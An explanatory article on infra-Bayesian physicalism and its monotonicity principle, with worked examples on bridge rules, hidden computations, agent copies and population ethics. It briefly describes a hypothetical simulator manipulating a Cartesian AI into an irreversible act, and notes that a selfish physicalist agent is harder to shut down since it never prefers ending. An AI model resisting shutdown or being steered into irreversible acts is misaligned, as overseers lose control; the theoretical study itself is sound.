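# The monotonicity principle and other objections to infra-Bayesian physicalism

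## What is infra-Bayesian physicalism, and what problem was it built to solve?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for an agent that is part of the universe it reasons about. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The agent has joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. From these beliefs it works out which programs the universe runs, including its own. It cares only about which programs run and what they output.

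Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and decision in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by its worst case over the set. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), "physicalism" means that the agent gives itself no special place in its picture of the world. Philosophers more often use the word for the view that everything is physical, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision of the theory, describes IBP as "computationalist metaphysics", in which a thing exists if the universe somewhere carries out a particular computation.

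Infra-Bayesian physicalism is unfinished, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) calls it "still somewhat tentative". Its most disputed part is the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never wish that some computation did not run. Kosoy and Appel wanted to replace an older picture of what an agent is, not to restrict what it can want.

### The Cartesian agent

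The standard model of an ideal learner splits the universe into an agent and an environment. The agent sends out actions and receives observations, and nothing else crosses the boundary between the two. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent Cartesian, recalling Descartes's division between mind and matter. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A real agent is part of a world that existed before it was built and that can alter or destroy it. MIRI calls the problem of describing a learner without the boundary naturalized induction, and IBP is an attempt to solve it.

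Much of the case against the Cartesian picture concerns bridge rules. The laws of physics describe fields and particles and give no observer a privileged role. A Cartesian agent cannot use those laws alone, because its hypotheses have to predict its observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera. It also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where the camera is in the physical world, how the physical state there turns into pixel values, and how the agent's commands turn into movements.

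Adding a bridge rule makes a hypothesis less probable to an agent that follows Occam's razor. Such an agent uses a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its description. In the usual version, each additional bit halves the probability. Kosoy and Appel think that a bridge rule probably takes longer to describe than the laws of physics, so the agent has to accept a complicated hypothesis even if the physics is simple. The agent also starts out considering itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long.

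One can reply that the extra description length is tolerable, because an ideal predictor makes only roughly a kilobyte's worth of mistakes before it learns a kilobyte of bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can do far worse. Their example is a game in which an agent must enter a password and gets a reward only if the whole password is right. Describing a password of n binary digits takes n bits, but finding it takes a number of attempts that grows like 2ⁿ. With twenty digits there are already about a million possibilities. The example shows that extra description length can ruin a learner. It doesn't show whether a bridge rule is like a password, which a learner must guess whole, or like a language, which it can pick up piece by piece.

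Besides needing long bridge rules, a Cartesian agent can find implausible physical hypotheses simple. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described an AI whose camera is covered by a towel, so that every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant, one of the basic constants of physics, changes. A scientist would reject this hypothesis, but a Cartesian agent would take it seriously, because "all pixels black" is a very short phrase in the language of its observations and adds almost nothing to the hypothesis's length. The same event is extremely complicated to specify in the language of physics, since a camera and a towel are only two of countless possible arrangements of matter.

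A Cartesian agent also has trouble with questions about origins. People favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they then use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as an axiom, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining that existence.

Bridge rules may even make an AI easier to manipulate. Kosoy and Appel imagine that a superintelligence in a hypothetical universe wants to influence ours. It simulates the surroundings of a Cartesian AI and arranges the simulation so that the bridge rule to the AI's observations is very short. Because the AI prefers short hypotheses, it becomes nearly certain that it lives in the simulation. The superintelligence can then make the simulation depart from reality at a moment when doing so will tempt the AI into an irreversible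 act.

Finally, the standard model limits what a Cartesian agent can value. Its loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, takes only actions and observations as inputs. But a person can care about somebody's suffering without ever seeing it, and an agent that wants paperclips may want them in places it will never look.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Without the boundary, the agent is part of the universe it is trying to model. It cannot hold a complete model of that universe, because the model would have to describe the agent as well as everything else. So none of the hypotheses it starts with is exactly true. Learning theorists call this the non-realizable setting, and ordinary Bayesian learning has few guarantees there.

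Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an observer who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias. The observer estimates the chance of heads by Laplace's rule, which divides the number of heads so far plus one by the number of flips plus two. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After fifteen flips the observer has seen ten tails and puts the chance of another at 11 in 17, or about 65 percent, but the next sixteen flips all come up heads. The estimate never becomes a good one, however long the observer watches.

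Kosoy and Appel had built a theory for such situations the year before, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel signed as Diffractor. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and fleshed out the proofs. The theory builds on older work on credal sets. A credal set is a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief, where "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Levi with the term and Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. An agent with a credal set has Knightian uncertainty, which means it regards every distribution in the set as possible but assigns them no weights.

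An infra-Bayesian hypothesis has the advantage that it can describe part of the world correctly without specifying the rest. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent has thought of. A Bayesian has to assume something about the odd bits, perhaps that they are fair coin flips. If that assumption is wrong, it can also spoil what the Bayesian learns about the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the pattern in the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

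An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected loss to minimise. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent works out the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set gives for each policy, then chooses the policy for which that loss is lowest. It is as if an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, saw the policy and then picked the worst distribution available. The theory does not require Murphy to exist. If the world is not hostile, the agent does better than its worst case, which remains as a guarantee. Murphy's choices are also limited, because the agent still gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses, and Murphy can choose only among the possibilities that each hypothesis leaves open.

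A bet from Gelb shows how this rule differs from ordinary averaging. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four combinations of answers is equally likely. A very good predictor called Omega chooses one question to ask. The player may answer yes or no, or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that any answer has an even chance of being right. He plays because his expected gain is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or five cents a round. But his answers to both questions are right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask a question that Bob will get wrong, so his actual expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of probability distributions that includes every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Her worst-case expectation is a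 loss if she plays and zero if she declines, so she declines. If Omega chose questions by tossing a coin, she would be giving up an expected gain of five cents a round.

### One program with one bit of output

IBP applies this machinery to beliefs about computation and physics. Suppose a single program, P, outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent does not know which. The output is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi, but an agent with limited computing power can be ignorant of mathematical facts as well as physical ones.

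A computational universe, written y, assigns one output to each program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such universes. With P alone, Γ has two elements, 0 and 1. With two such programs it has four, and with ten it has 1,024. Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy and Appel let y assign them one anyway, which is harmless because there can never be evidence about it.

The physical state space, Φ, is the set of ways the physical universe could be. A state in Φ can be an entire history of the universe, and each hypothesis may describe it in its own terms: one in terms of tennis balls and people, another in terms of atoms or quantum fields. For P, a crude Φ will do, with a computer screen that shows either 0 or 1. A hypothesis is then a joint belief about Γ and Φ. It might say, for instance, that the screen shows whatever P outputs. (Strictly, the members of the set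 are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one.)

The remaining ingredient, the manifest facts α, is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. If the computer runs P and the screen shows 1, the physical world rules out P outputting 0, so α is {1}. If nothing depends on P, the physical world is compatible with either output, so α is {0, 1}. The true y must be in α, because the world cannot rule out what is the case. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of all pairs (y, α) that meet this condition, and for P there are four such pairs.

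| Pair (y, α) | Output of P | Does the universe run P? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}) | 0 | Yes |
| (1, {1}) | 1 | Yes |
| (0, {0, 1}) | 0 | No |
| (1, {0, 1}) | 1 | No |

Counterintuitively, a smaller α means that more computations are running. Each computation the universe carries out settles a fact, which removes elements from α. With two one-bit programs, α has four elements when neither runs, two when only one runs, and one when both do. The physical world might also settle that the two programs give the same output without settling what that output is, in which case α would be {00, 11}.

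A physicalist agent's loss function takes a pair in elΓ as its input and does not involve Φ. The agent's values therefore concern which computations run and what they output, regardless of what the universe consists of, and can cover things the agent never observes. If some computation amounts to a person suffering, the loss can depend on whether the universe runs that computation anywhere.

### How the agent finds itself in the world

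A hypothesis about Γ and Φ does not mention α, so the agent needs a way to derive α from the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel do this with an operation called the bridge transform. Informally, the transform counts a program as running in the universe if the physical world would look different were the program's output different.

For P, the agent works out what its hypothesis implies the screen would show if P output 0 and if P output 1. If the screen would show 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the universe runs P. If the screen would look the same in both cases, the agent has no reason to think that P runs. Between these extremes, the answer is probabilistic. For example, if the screen shows the correct digit only 80 percent of the time, the two distributions over what it shows overlap by 40 percent, and the hypothesis allows a probability of up to 40 percent that the universe does not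 run P.

A theory of physicalist agents needs infra-Bayesianism because the agent has to treat both outputs of P as possible in order to compare them. Knightian uncertainty about P keeps both cases available, and the agent can suppose that P outputs 0 by discarding every distribution that gives any probability to 1.

The same test serves as a bridge rule, without anyone having to specify where the agent's camera is. An agent is itself a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action, and Kosoy and Appel assume that it knows its own source code. In Kosoy's example to Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as the latest input, and supposes first that the program outputs "raise the left hand" and then that it outputs "raise the right hand." If the physical world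 would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the agent on that input, which means the agent sees a red room.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the other faults of the Cartesian picture become less severe in the same way. A hypothesis in which a law of physics changes when one camera goes black is now long and contrived, because it has to pick out the camera in physical terms. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, or one, or several, so a theory can be favored for making the agent's existence likely. The hypothetical simulator can still attempt its attack, but a short bridge rule no longer gives it an overwhelming advantage. These are arguments about how the formalism should behave. The 2021 work proved the basic mathematical properties of the bridge transform, but not that physicalist agents learn faster than Cartesian ones.

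### How the agent scores a policy

A policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible history. To score a policy, the agent starts from its prior, which gives each hypothesis an ordinary probability. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states, and mixes the results according to the prior into a single set of distributions over pairs (y, α). It then keeps only the distributions in which its own program follows the policy. The policy's score is the highest expected loss among those that remain, and the best policy has the lowest score.

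Suppose an agent can press a button that starts P. Its loss is 0 if P runs and 10 if P does not, and its only hypothesis is that the button works with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If the agent presses the button, Murphy sets the probability at 0.7, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it does not press the button, the worst case is that P never runs and the loss is 10, so the agent presses it.

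One refinement deals with the false memories an agent would have if somebody ran its program on a history that never took place. An agent that held itself responsible for its behaviour in every such simulation could never rely on its memories, and without them it could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the program to match the policy only on histories where the universe has also run the agent on every earlier stage and the agent acted as it remembers. Similarly, if the agent uses a computer, they require the match only where the computer has given correct results. They called this definition tentative.

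The original theory allows an agent that wants P to run, like the one with the button, but not an agent that wants to prevent it. Its monotonicity principle requires that a physicalist agent's loss never rise when more computations run. Yet humans do seem to want some things not to happen, such as a life of unrelieved torture. In a review posted beneath *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* about a year after it appeared, Kosoy called this apparent contradiction with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and added that "every solution I know requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

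## Why must a physicalist agent prefer that more computations run?

The monotonicity principle follows from two parts of the theory, neither of which is about values. One is the bridge transform, which can make an agent certain that a program runs but never certain that one does not. The other is the rule that the agent judges each policy by its worst case. If an agent dislikes a program, then whatever it does to prevent the program from running, "the worst case is always that it runs", as Kosoy told Filan. The dislike therefore counts equally against every policy and does not affect what the agent does.

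A physicalist agent can be indifferent to whether some extra computations run, but it can never act on a preference against one running.

### The two conditions of the bridge transform

A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. If a contribution belongs to the set, so does any contribution that results from removing some of its probability. The bridge transform turns Θ into Br(Θ), a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). Under Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

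1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, pr(χ · (s × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ

The first condition requires y to be in α in every triple in the support of θ, which is the set of triples to which θ gives some probability. Likewise, y is in α in every pair in elΓ.

The second condition must hold for every function s that assigns to each computational universe y a replacement s(y), which may be y itself. The expression (s × id)∗θ moves all the probability on (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x). Multiplying by χ then discards the probability on any triple whose new universe is not in α. Finally, pr drops α from the triples, and the resulting contribution over pairs must belong to Θ.

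The test is based on the idea that if α contains both y and y′, nothing in the physical state should depend on which of them is true. Replacing one with the other should then produce a belief that the agent already considered possible. The theory needs contributions as well as ordinary probability distributions because the test involves discarding some of the probability, which leaves a total below one.

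One of the functions s maps every universe to itself. For that s, the test requires that dropping α from θ yield a member of Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which programs run without changing the agent's beliefs about outputs and physics.

### A noisy screen

Suppose again that P is the only program and that a screen shows its output unreliably, this time with a different error rate for each output. The agent knows these rates but has Knightian uncertainty about the output.

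| Screen | Probability if P outputs 0 | Probability if P outputs 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shows 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7. The overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of the last column, is 0.3. By Proposition 2.6 of the theory, the highest probability the bridge transform allows for "P does not run" is one minus the total variation distance, which equals the overlap.

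The 0.3 is the most probability Murphy can put on P not running (α = {0, 1}) when P outputs 0. The screen shows 0 with probability 0.9, of which Murphy assigns 0.2 to α = {0, 1} and 0.7 to α = {0}. The screen shows 1 with probability 0.1, and Murphy assigns all of that to α = {0, 1}.

Under the swap that replaces output 0 with output 1, the test discards the 0.7, because 1 is not in {0}. The 0.2 and the 0.1 remain and are now attached to output 1. If P outputs 1, the hypothesis gives the two readings probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the remaining amounts are within its limits and the contribution passes. If Murphy had assigned 0.25 to α = {0, 1} where the screen shows 0, the contribution would have failed, because the swap would have put 0.25 on a reading to which the hypothesis gives at most 0.2. The most Murphy can assign to α = {0, 1} is therefore 0.3 in total.

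Murphy can also put all the probability on α = {0}, so that P certainly runs. The swap then moves all of it outside α, where the test discards it. This leaves the contribution with no probability anywhere, which every hypothesis contains. The probability that P does not run can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.3.

The proofs appended to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* show that the same construction works for any hypothesis and any number of programs. It takes any contribution in Θ and pairs each universe y with α = {y}. A swap either leaves y alone, which changes nothing, or moves it out of α, and the test discards it. So whatever the agent believes about physics, the transform leaves open the possibility that the universe runs every program under consideration.

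The agent can be certain that P runs, for example when a screen always shows P's output correctly. The closest it ever comes to believing that P does not run is when the screen has no connection with P, in which case the probability that P does not run could be anything from 0 to 1.

The asymmetry matters once we assign losses. Consider one agent that loses 10 if P does not run and another that loses 10 if P runs, where each loses nothing otherwise. Their worst-case expected losses are as follows.

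| Connection between P and the screen | Agent that wants P to run | Agent that wants P not to run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (overlap 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Noisy (overlap 0.3) | 3 | 10 |
| None (overlap 1) | 10 | 10 |

The agent that wants P to run has a reason to give P a good connection to the screen. The agent that wants P not to run gets a score of 10 whatever it does, so it would not give up anything to cut the wire.

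### Why the transform leaves further computations open

Kosoy and Appel express this one-sidedness as a general property, downward closure (Proposition 2.4). They order the triples so that (y, α′, x) is at or below (y, α, x) whenever α′ is a subset of α. More computations run in a lower triple. Downward closure means that if Murphy takes a contribution in Br(Θ) and moves some of its probability to lower triples, the result is also in Br(Θ).

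The proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* restates the swap test as a set of upper limits on how much probability may survive each swap. When α gets smaller, it contains fewer replacement universes, so less probability survives. A contribution that was within all the limits is therefore still within them after the move. The definition has no lower limits that could stop Murphy from adding computations.

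Kosoy and Appel's definition sets no lower limits. They chose it largely for its mathematical properties, one of which conflicts with such limits. An agent can refine a hypothesis, making it more informative, by ruling out some of its possibilities. Proposition 2.9 guarantees that this never adds possibilities about which programs run.

An agent can also refine a hypothesis by describing the physical world in finer detail. Suppose a memory cell behind the noisy screen always holds P's exact output. In a description that includes the cell, the physical states for the two outputs never coincide, so P certainly runs. By Proposition 2.10, if the agent applies the transform to the detailed description and then forgets the detail, every belief it ends up with is already among those it would have got from the rougher description.

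In this example, the detailed description yields the belief that P certainly runs, so the transform of the screen-only description must include that belief too. If the transform had fixed the probability that P does not run at exactly 0.3, the detailed description of the same machine would have contradicted it.

The requirement also protects the agent's guarantees. The agent that wants P to run has a worst-case loss of 3 when it considers only the screen, and 0 when it also considers the memory cell. Under these two propositions, more detail can never make a guarantee worse. But if the agent that wants P not to run had relied on a fixed probability of 0.7 that P runs, its expected loss would have been 7 with the screen alone and 10 with the cell included, so 7 would not have been the worst case.

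Extra detail does not always reveal extra computations. Suppose the agent adds the screen's temperature to its description, and the temperature depends on what the screen shows but has no other connection with P. Proposition 2.11 implies that the agent's beliefs about which programs run do not change. A finer description can reveal another running program only if the added detail depends on that program's output in a way the rougher description did not capture.

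But the agent can never know that it has reached the last level of detail, because nothing limits how far its description of the world can be refined. Kosoy gave Filan the extreme example that even if our best description of the world is in terms of quantum fields, something below that level might encode a great many suffering humans. The agent has to keep that possibility open.

Giving the hypotheses ordinary probabilities doesn't help. Even if the agent is almost sure of a very detailed hypothesis in which the universe contains only a few particles of gas, the bridge transform of that hypothesis still includes the possibility that every program runs. So does the transform of every other hypothesis in the prior. Murphy can choose that possibility in each transform, and mixing the results according to the prior then gives a belief in which every program runs with probability one.

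The argument from refinement is a good reason to think that further computations are possible, because nobody can prove that there is no structure below the level that physics currently describes. But it gives no reason to think that they are likely, or that a program the agent dislikes is more likely to be among them than one it likes. The theory assigns these possibilities no probabilities within a hypothesis, so the agent's loss function determines which of them matters.

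### What happens to the loss function

Nothing in the formalism prevents anyone from writing down a loss function that rises when more computations run. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1 shows that doing so has no effect, because the agent will behave as if it had a different loss function, one that obeys the monotonicity principle. If the original is L, the effective loss function is

L*(y, α) = max { L(y, α′) : y ∈ α′ ⊆ α }.

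The effective loss of an outcome is the highest loss that could result from adding computations to it, or from adding none. Running more computations can never raise the effective loss, because fewer are then left to add, so the maximum covers fewer cases.

The proof is again in the appendices to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Given any allowed contribution, Murphy can move the probability on each α to whichever smaller α′ has the highest loss. Downward closure ensures that the result is also allowed, and its expected value of L is at least as high as the original contribution's expected value of L*. The worst case for L is therefore at least as high as the worst case for L*. It can't be higher, because L never exceeds L*, so the two worst cases are equal.

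Suppose program S amounts to a life of suffering and program H amounts to a happy one. An agent assigns a loss of 3 to a universe that runs neither. Running S adds 10 to the loss, and running H subtracts 3.

| What the universe runs | Loss | Losses Murphy can reach by adding programs | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3, 13, 0, 10 | 13 |
| Only S | 13 | 13, 10 | 13 |
| Only H | 0 | 0, 10 | 10 |
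| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(If neither program runs, the physical world might still settle some fact about the two outputs together, such as whether they are equal. The table assumes that no such case has a loss above 13.)

The agent's original loss is 3 for a universe with neither life and 10 for a universe with both, so by that measure it should much prefer neither. But its effective loss is 13 for neither and still 10 for both, so it prefers both. Suppose it has a switch that starts both programs. If it leaves the switch off, Murphy supposes that S is running somewhere anyway and H is not, and the loss is 13. The agent therefore turns the switch on, because then both programs certainly run, Murphy has nothing left to add, and the loss is only 10.

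The agent is also indifferent to S, because adding S leaves the effective loss at 13 if H isn't running and at 10 if it is. If the happy life were already running and the agent could stop the life of suffering without giving anything up, it would have no reason to do so.

The agent's effective loss is 10 if H runs and 13 if it does not, which is what the original loss would be if S were always running. The agent has therefore not come to like suffering. Any loss function that adds up separate amounts for separate programs works the same way. Every program the agent dislikes counts as already running, so its effective loss depends only on which of the programs it likes also run.

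Effective losses can make the agent accept very bad gambles. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of running only H and a 99 percent chance of running only S. Under the original losses, using the machine has an expected loss of 0.99 × 13 = 12.87, compared with 3 for leaving it alone. Under the effective losses, using it has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 13 = 12.97, compared with 13 for leaving it alone, so the agent uses it.

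A Bayesian with the original losses could allow for hidden computations without behaving like this. If it thought S had a 1 percent chance of running unseen when it had started neither program, its expected loss from leaving the first switch off would be 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 13 = 3.1, still far below the 10 for turning the switch on.

The agent keeps some of its original preferences. If it has to start exactly one of the two programs, it starts H, because 10 is lower than 13. For two programs, the monotonicity principle requires only that no outcome be worse than running neither program or better than running both. Within those limits, an agent can rank "only S" and "only H" in either order and by any margin. A loss function that already meets these requirements is identical to its effective version.

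The agent can still care about what programs output, because the maximum in L* is taken with y held fixed. For example, suppose a program simulates a society and outputs 1 if its members flourish and 0 if they are miserable. The loss is 3 if the program does not run, 0 if it runs and outputs 1, and 10 if it runs and outputs 0. If the output is 1, the effective loss is 3 when the program does not run and 0 when it does. If the output is 0, the effective loss is 10 in both cases. So the agent prefers an output of 1. If it is a member of the simulated society and its actions affect the output, it has a reason to act well. But if the output is 0 regardless, the agent gains nothing by preventing the simulation.

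### The agent's own program

The derivation so far omits the step in which the agent keeps only the distributions where its own program follows the policy. Proposition 3.1 requires a downward-closed set, and this step can produce a set that is not downward closed.

Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.5 states the exact rule, including the exception for false memories. A history counts as a real memory only if, in every universe in α, the agent's program takes the recorded action at each earlier stage. (The requirement that the agent's computer give correct results depends on y, not α.) The policy permits a pair (y, α) if, in y, the agent's program does what the policy prescribes on every history that counts.

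When more computations run, α shrinks, so it is easier for all the universes in it to agree. More histories then count as real, so the program has to match the policy on more of them, and the policy permits fewer pairs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* spells out the reverse of this step in its proof that a selfish physicalist agent in a suitable Cartesian world gets the same score as a Cartesian agent. If Murphy adds a computation to a permitted pair, the resulting pair may not be permitted.

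Suppose a policy is to turn right at each of two successive junctions. Murphy considers a universe y in which the agent's program turns right at the first junction and left at the second. As long as α leaves the first turn unsettled, the agent at the second junction has no real memory of getting there, so the left turn doesn't count against y and the policy permits the pair. If Murphy adds the computation of the agent at the first junction, the memory becomes real. The left turn now violates the policy, and Murphy has to give up that pair.

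If losses are never negative, the argument still works when Murphy takes the maximum only over additions that the policy permits. Whether S and H run doesn't affect what the agent's program does, so adding them makes no new histories real, and the effective losses are still 13, 13, 10 and 10.

For the agent's own copies, the result depends on what the agent dislikes about them. If it dislikes their existence, its position is the same as with S. Murphy can choose a universe in which the agent's program follows the policy on every history, and suppose that every program runs. This is consistent with the policy, so an agent that would rather not run can't improve its worst case by arranging not to run.

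If instead the agent dislikes something that its copies might do, its choice of policy does matter. Murphy can add a copy with real memories only if that copy follows the policy, so a policy of never doing harm rules out copies that remember their real past and do harm. Murphy can add copies with false memories whether or not they follow the policy. For losses of this kind, the formula for L* may not give the effective loss, because the policy may forbid the worst addition.

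These problems don't arise for a non-negative loss function that obeys the monotonicity principle from the start. Running fewer computations then raises the loss and also loosens the restriction on what the agent's program does. Both effects favour Murphy, who therefore has no reason to add computations.

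## Which human values does the principle exclude, and can the conflict be explained away?

The monotonicity principle excludes any preference for a universe that runs no programs over one that runs some. If the universe runs no programs, the physical world doesn't determine any of their outputs, so α is the whole of Γ. Every other α is a subset of Γ, so every other outcome adds computations to this one, and under the principle those additions cannot raise the agent's loss. With program outputs held fixed, the total destruction of the universe is therefore at least as bad as anything else that could happen, however much suffering the alternative contains.

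At the opposite extreme, α contains only the true y, and the universe runs every program under consideration. The principle requires that no outcome with the same outputs have a lower loss, even though this one includes every life of torment among those programs as well as every happy one.

The principle also covers worlds that have no contact with ours. Suppose someone could create a universe, causally cut off from this one, whose inhabitants only suffered. Creating it would add computations and remove none, so a physicalist agent could not count this as making things worse. Kosoy drew this conclusion in a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, writing that for an agent that obeys the principle, "there can be no net-negative world."

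Many people have preferences that contradict the monotonicity principle. A patient in incurable pain may want to die, and a couple may decide against conceiving a child who would live briefly and in agony. Most of us would rather a distant planet stay barren than become a torture camp.

### Red rooms and green rooms

The same reader then asked whether the principle sets a baseline, to which the agent's real values are added. Kosoy answered that it is only an inequality and gave an example. An agent has no memory and can have just two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Program R is the agent choosing an action after it sees red, and program G is the agent choosing an action after it sees green. If we ignore partial connections between the programs, the universe can run neither, only R, only G, or both. The principle then requires

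L(neither) ≥ L(only R) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(only G) ≥ L(both).

The agent may rank "only R" and "only G" in either order, as with the happy life and the life of suffering. Here are two possible sets of losses for an agent that dislikes green rooms.

| What the universe runs | Losses the principle allows | Losses the principle forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only R | 0.1 | 0.2 |
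| Only G | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The agent with the allowed losses strongly dislikes green rooms. It prefers a gamble between seeing red and seeing nothing to the certainty of seeing green, as long as the chance of red is better than one in nine. But it is indifferent to seeing a green room in addition to a red one, and it still prefers seeing green to seeing nothing.

The agent with the forbidden losses thinks a green room is worse than no experience. This violates the principle twice, because adding G raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.9 when nothing else is running and from 0.2 to 0.6 when R is running.

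The principle conflicts with some human values when the choice is whether an experience happens at all. Most everyday choices replace one experience with another, such as a dull evening with a pleasant one, and the principle permits strong preferences between the two. The example suggests that this is why the principle can seem harmless at first.

### The best-off copy decides

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences. In the Cartesian picture, its loss function applies to what Kosoy and Appel call a destiny, a complete sequence of actions and observations up to some fixed time. A physicalist agent may have several copies, and some of them may stop running early. Definition 3.1 of the theory turns the Cartesian loss L into a loss on pairs (y, α):

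L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories ha of [ max over destinies d that begin with ha of L(d) ].

An experienced history is a real history h followed by an action a, where the agent's program responds to h with a in every computational universe in α. The physical world then determines what the agent does after h, so the universe runs the agent on h. For each experienced history, the agent finds the highest loss among all the complete lives that could begin with it. It then takes the lowest of these losses.

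Suppose a life lasts two days, each either good or bad, and leave the agent's actions aside. The Cartesian loss is 0.1 for two good days, 0.5 for a good day and then a bad one, 0.6 for a bad day and then a good one, and 0.9 for two bad days. If the agent's only copy stops running after a good first day, the loss is that of the worst life that begins with a good day, which is 0.5. If it stops after a bad first day, the loss is 0.9. In both cases, dying is as bad for the agent as living through a bad second day.

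So death is never better than living on, although it can be better than some other lives. Dying after one good day has a loss of 0.5, which is better than the loss of 0.6 for a bad day followed by a good one. But a patient who has had one good day and expects agony the next can't prefer to die before then. This follows from the principle because living through the second day adds computations. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

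If there is only one copy and it lives to the end, L_phys equals the Cartesian loss, so the agent keeps all its ordinary preferences about how its life goes. With several copies, the best-off one determines the result. Suppose that losses range from 0 to 1 and that two copies have losses of 0.2 and 0.7. The total loss is 0.2. If the agent adds a third copy, in torment at 1.0, the total is still 0.2. (The copies must have different experiences. If their histories were identical, the theory would treat them as one computation.)

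Under this definition, the agent would also sacrifice one copy for a trivial gain to another. It would raise the second copy's loss from 0.7 to 1.0 to lower the first copy's from 0.2 to 0.19, since only the lowest loss counts.

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 3.1 "somewhat arbitrary", and the monotonicity principle does not require the indifference to everyone except the best-off copy. For example, the agent could instead maximise the copies' total credit, where each copy's credit is one minus its loss. It would then refuse the sacrifice, which lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.81, but it would still not object to the third copy, whose credit is zero.

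| Way of combining copies | Copies at 0.2 and 0.7 | With a third copy at 1.0 | Does the principle allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Total credit (higher is better) | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Average loss | 0.45 | 0.63 | No |
| Highest loss | 0.7 | 1.0 | No |
| Total loss | 0.9 | 1.9 | No |

No permitted rule can make the third copy count against the outcome. A selfish agent that obeys the principle must therefore accept any number of additional copies of itself, whatever happens to them.

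Kosoy and Appel use the same construction for agents that care about things other than themselves, such as one that wants as much diamond as possible. They think human preferences are not very different in form, since most of what we value concerns people and we have some implicit theory of what people are. For such agents, copies of the world take the place of copies of the agent. If the universe runs a paradise with a loss of 0.1 and a separate hell with a loss of 1.0, the overall loss is 0.1.

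### Lives that are worse than nothing

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people exist. Most philosophers in the field accept that some lives are not worth living, because they contain so much suffering and so little else that it would have been better if they had never begun. Parents who know that a child would have such a life seem to have a strong reason not to conceive it. Yet few people think that parents have a comparable duty to conceive a child merely because it would be happy. Jan Narveson drew attention to this pair of judgements in the 1960s, and Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry, now often called the procreation asymmetry.

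A physicalist agent can agree that there is no reason to create the happy child. The monotonicity principle requires only that an extra life not raise the loss, so the agent can be indifferent to happy lives. But it cannot agree that there is a reason not to create the miserable child, and that judgement is much less controversial. Utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare think there is a reason to create happy people, but they also subtract the welfare of the miserable. A physicalist agent that valued happy lives would have the asymmetry backwards, with a reason to create happy people and no reason to avoid creating miserable ones.

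The principle excludes most of the standard ways of ranking populations. On the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare, adding a life with negative welfare makes the outcome worse. On the average view, adding even a good life makes the outcome worse if that life is below the average. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, holds nearly the opposite of the principle.

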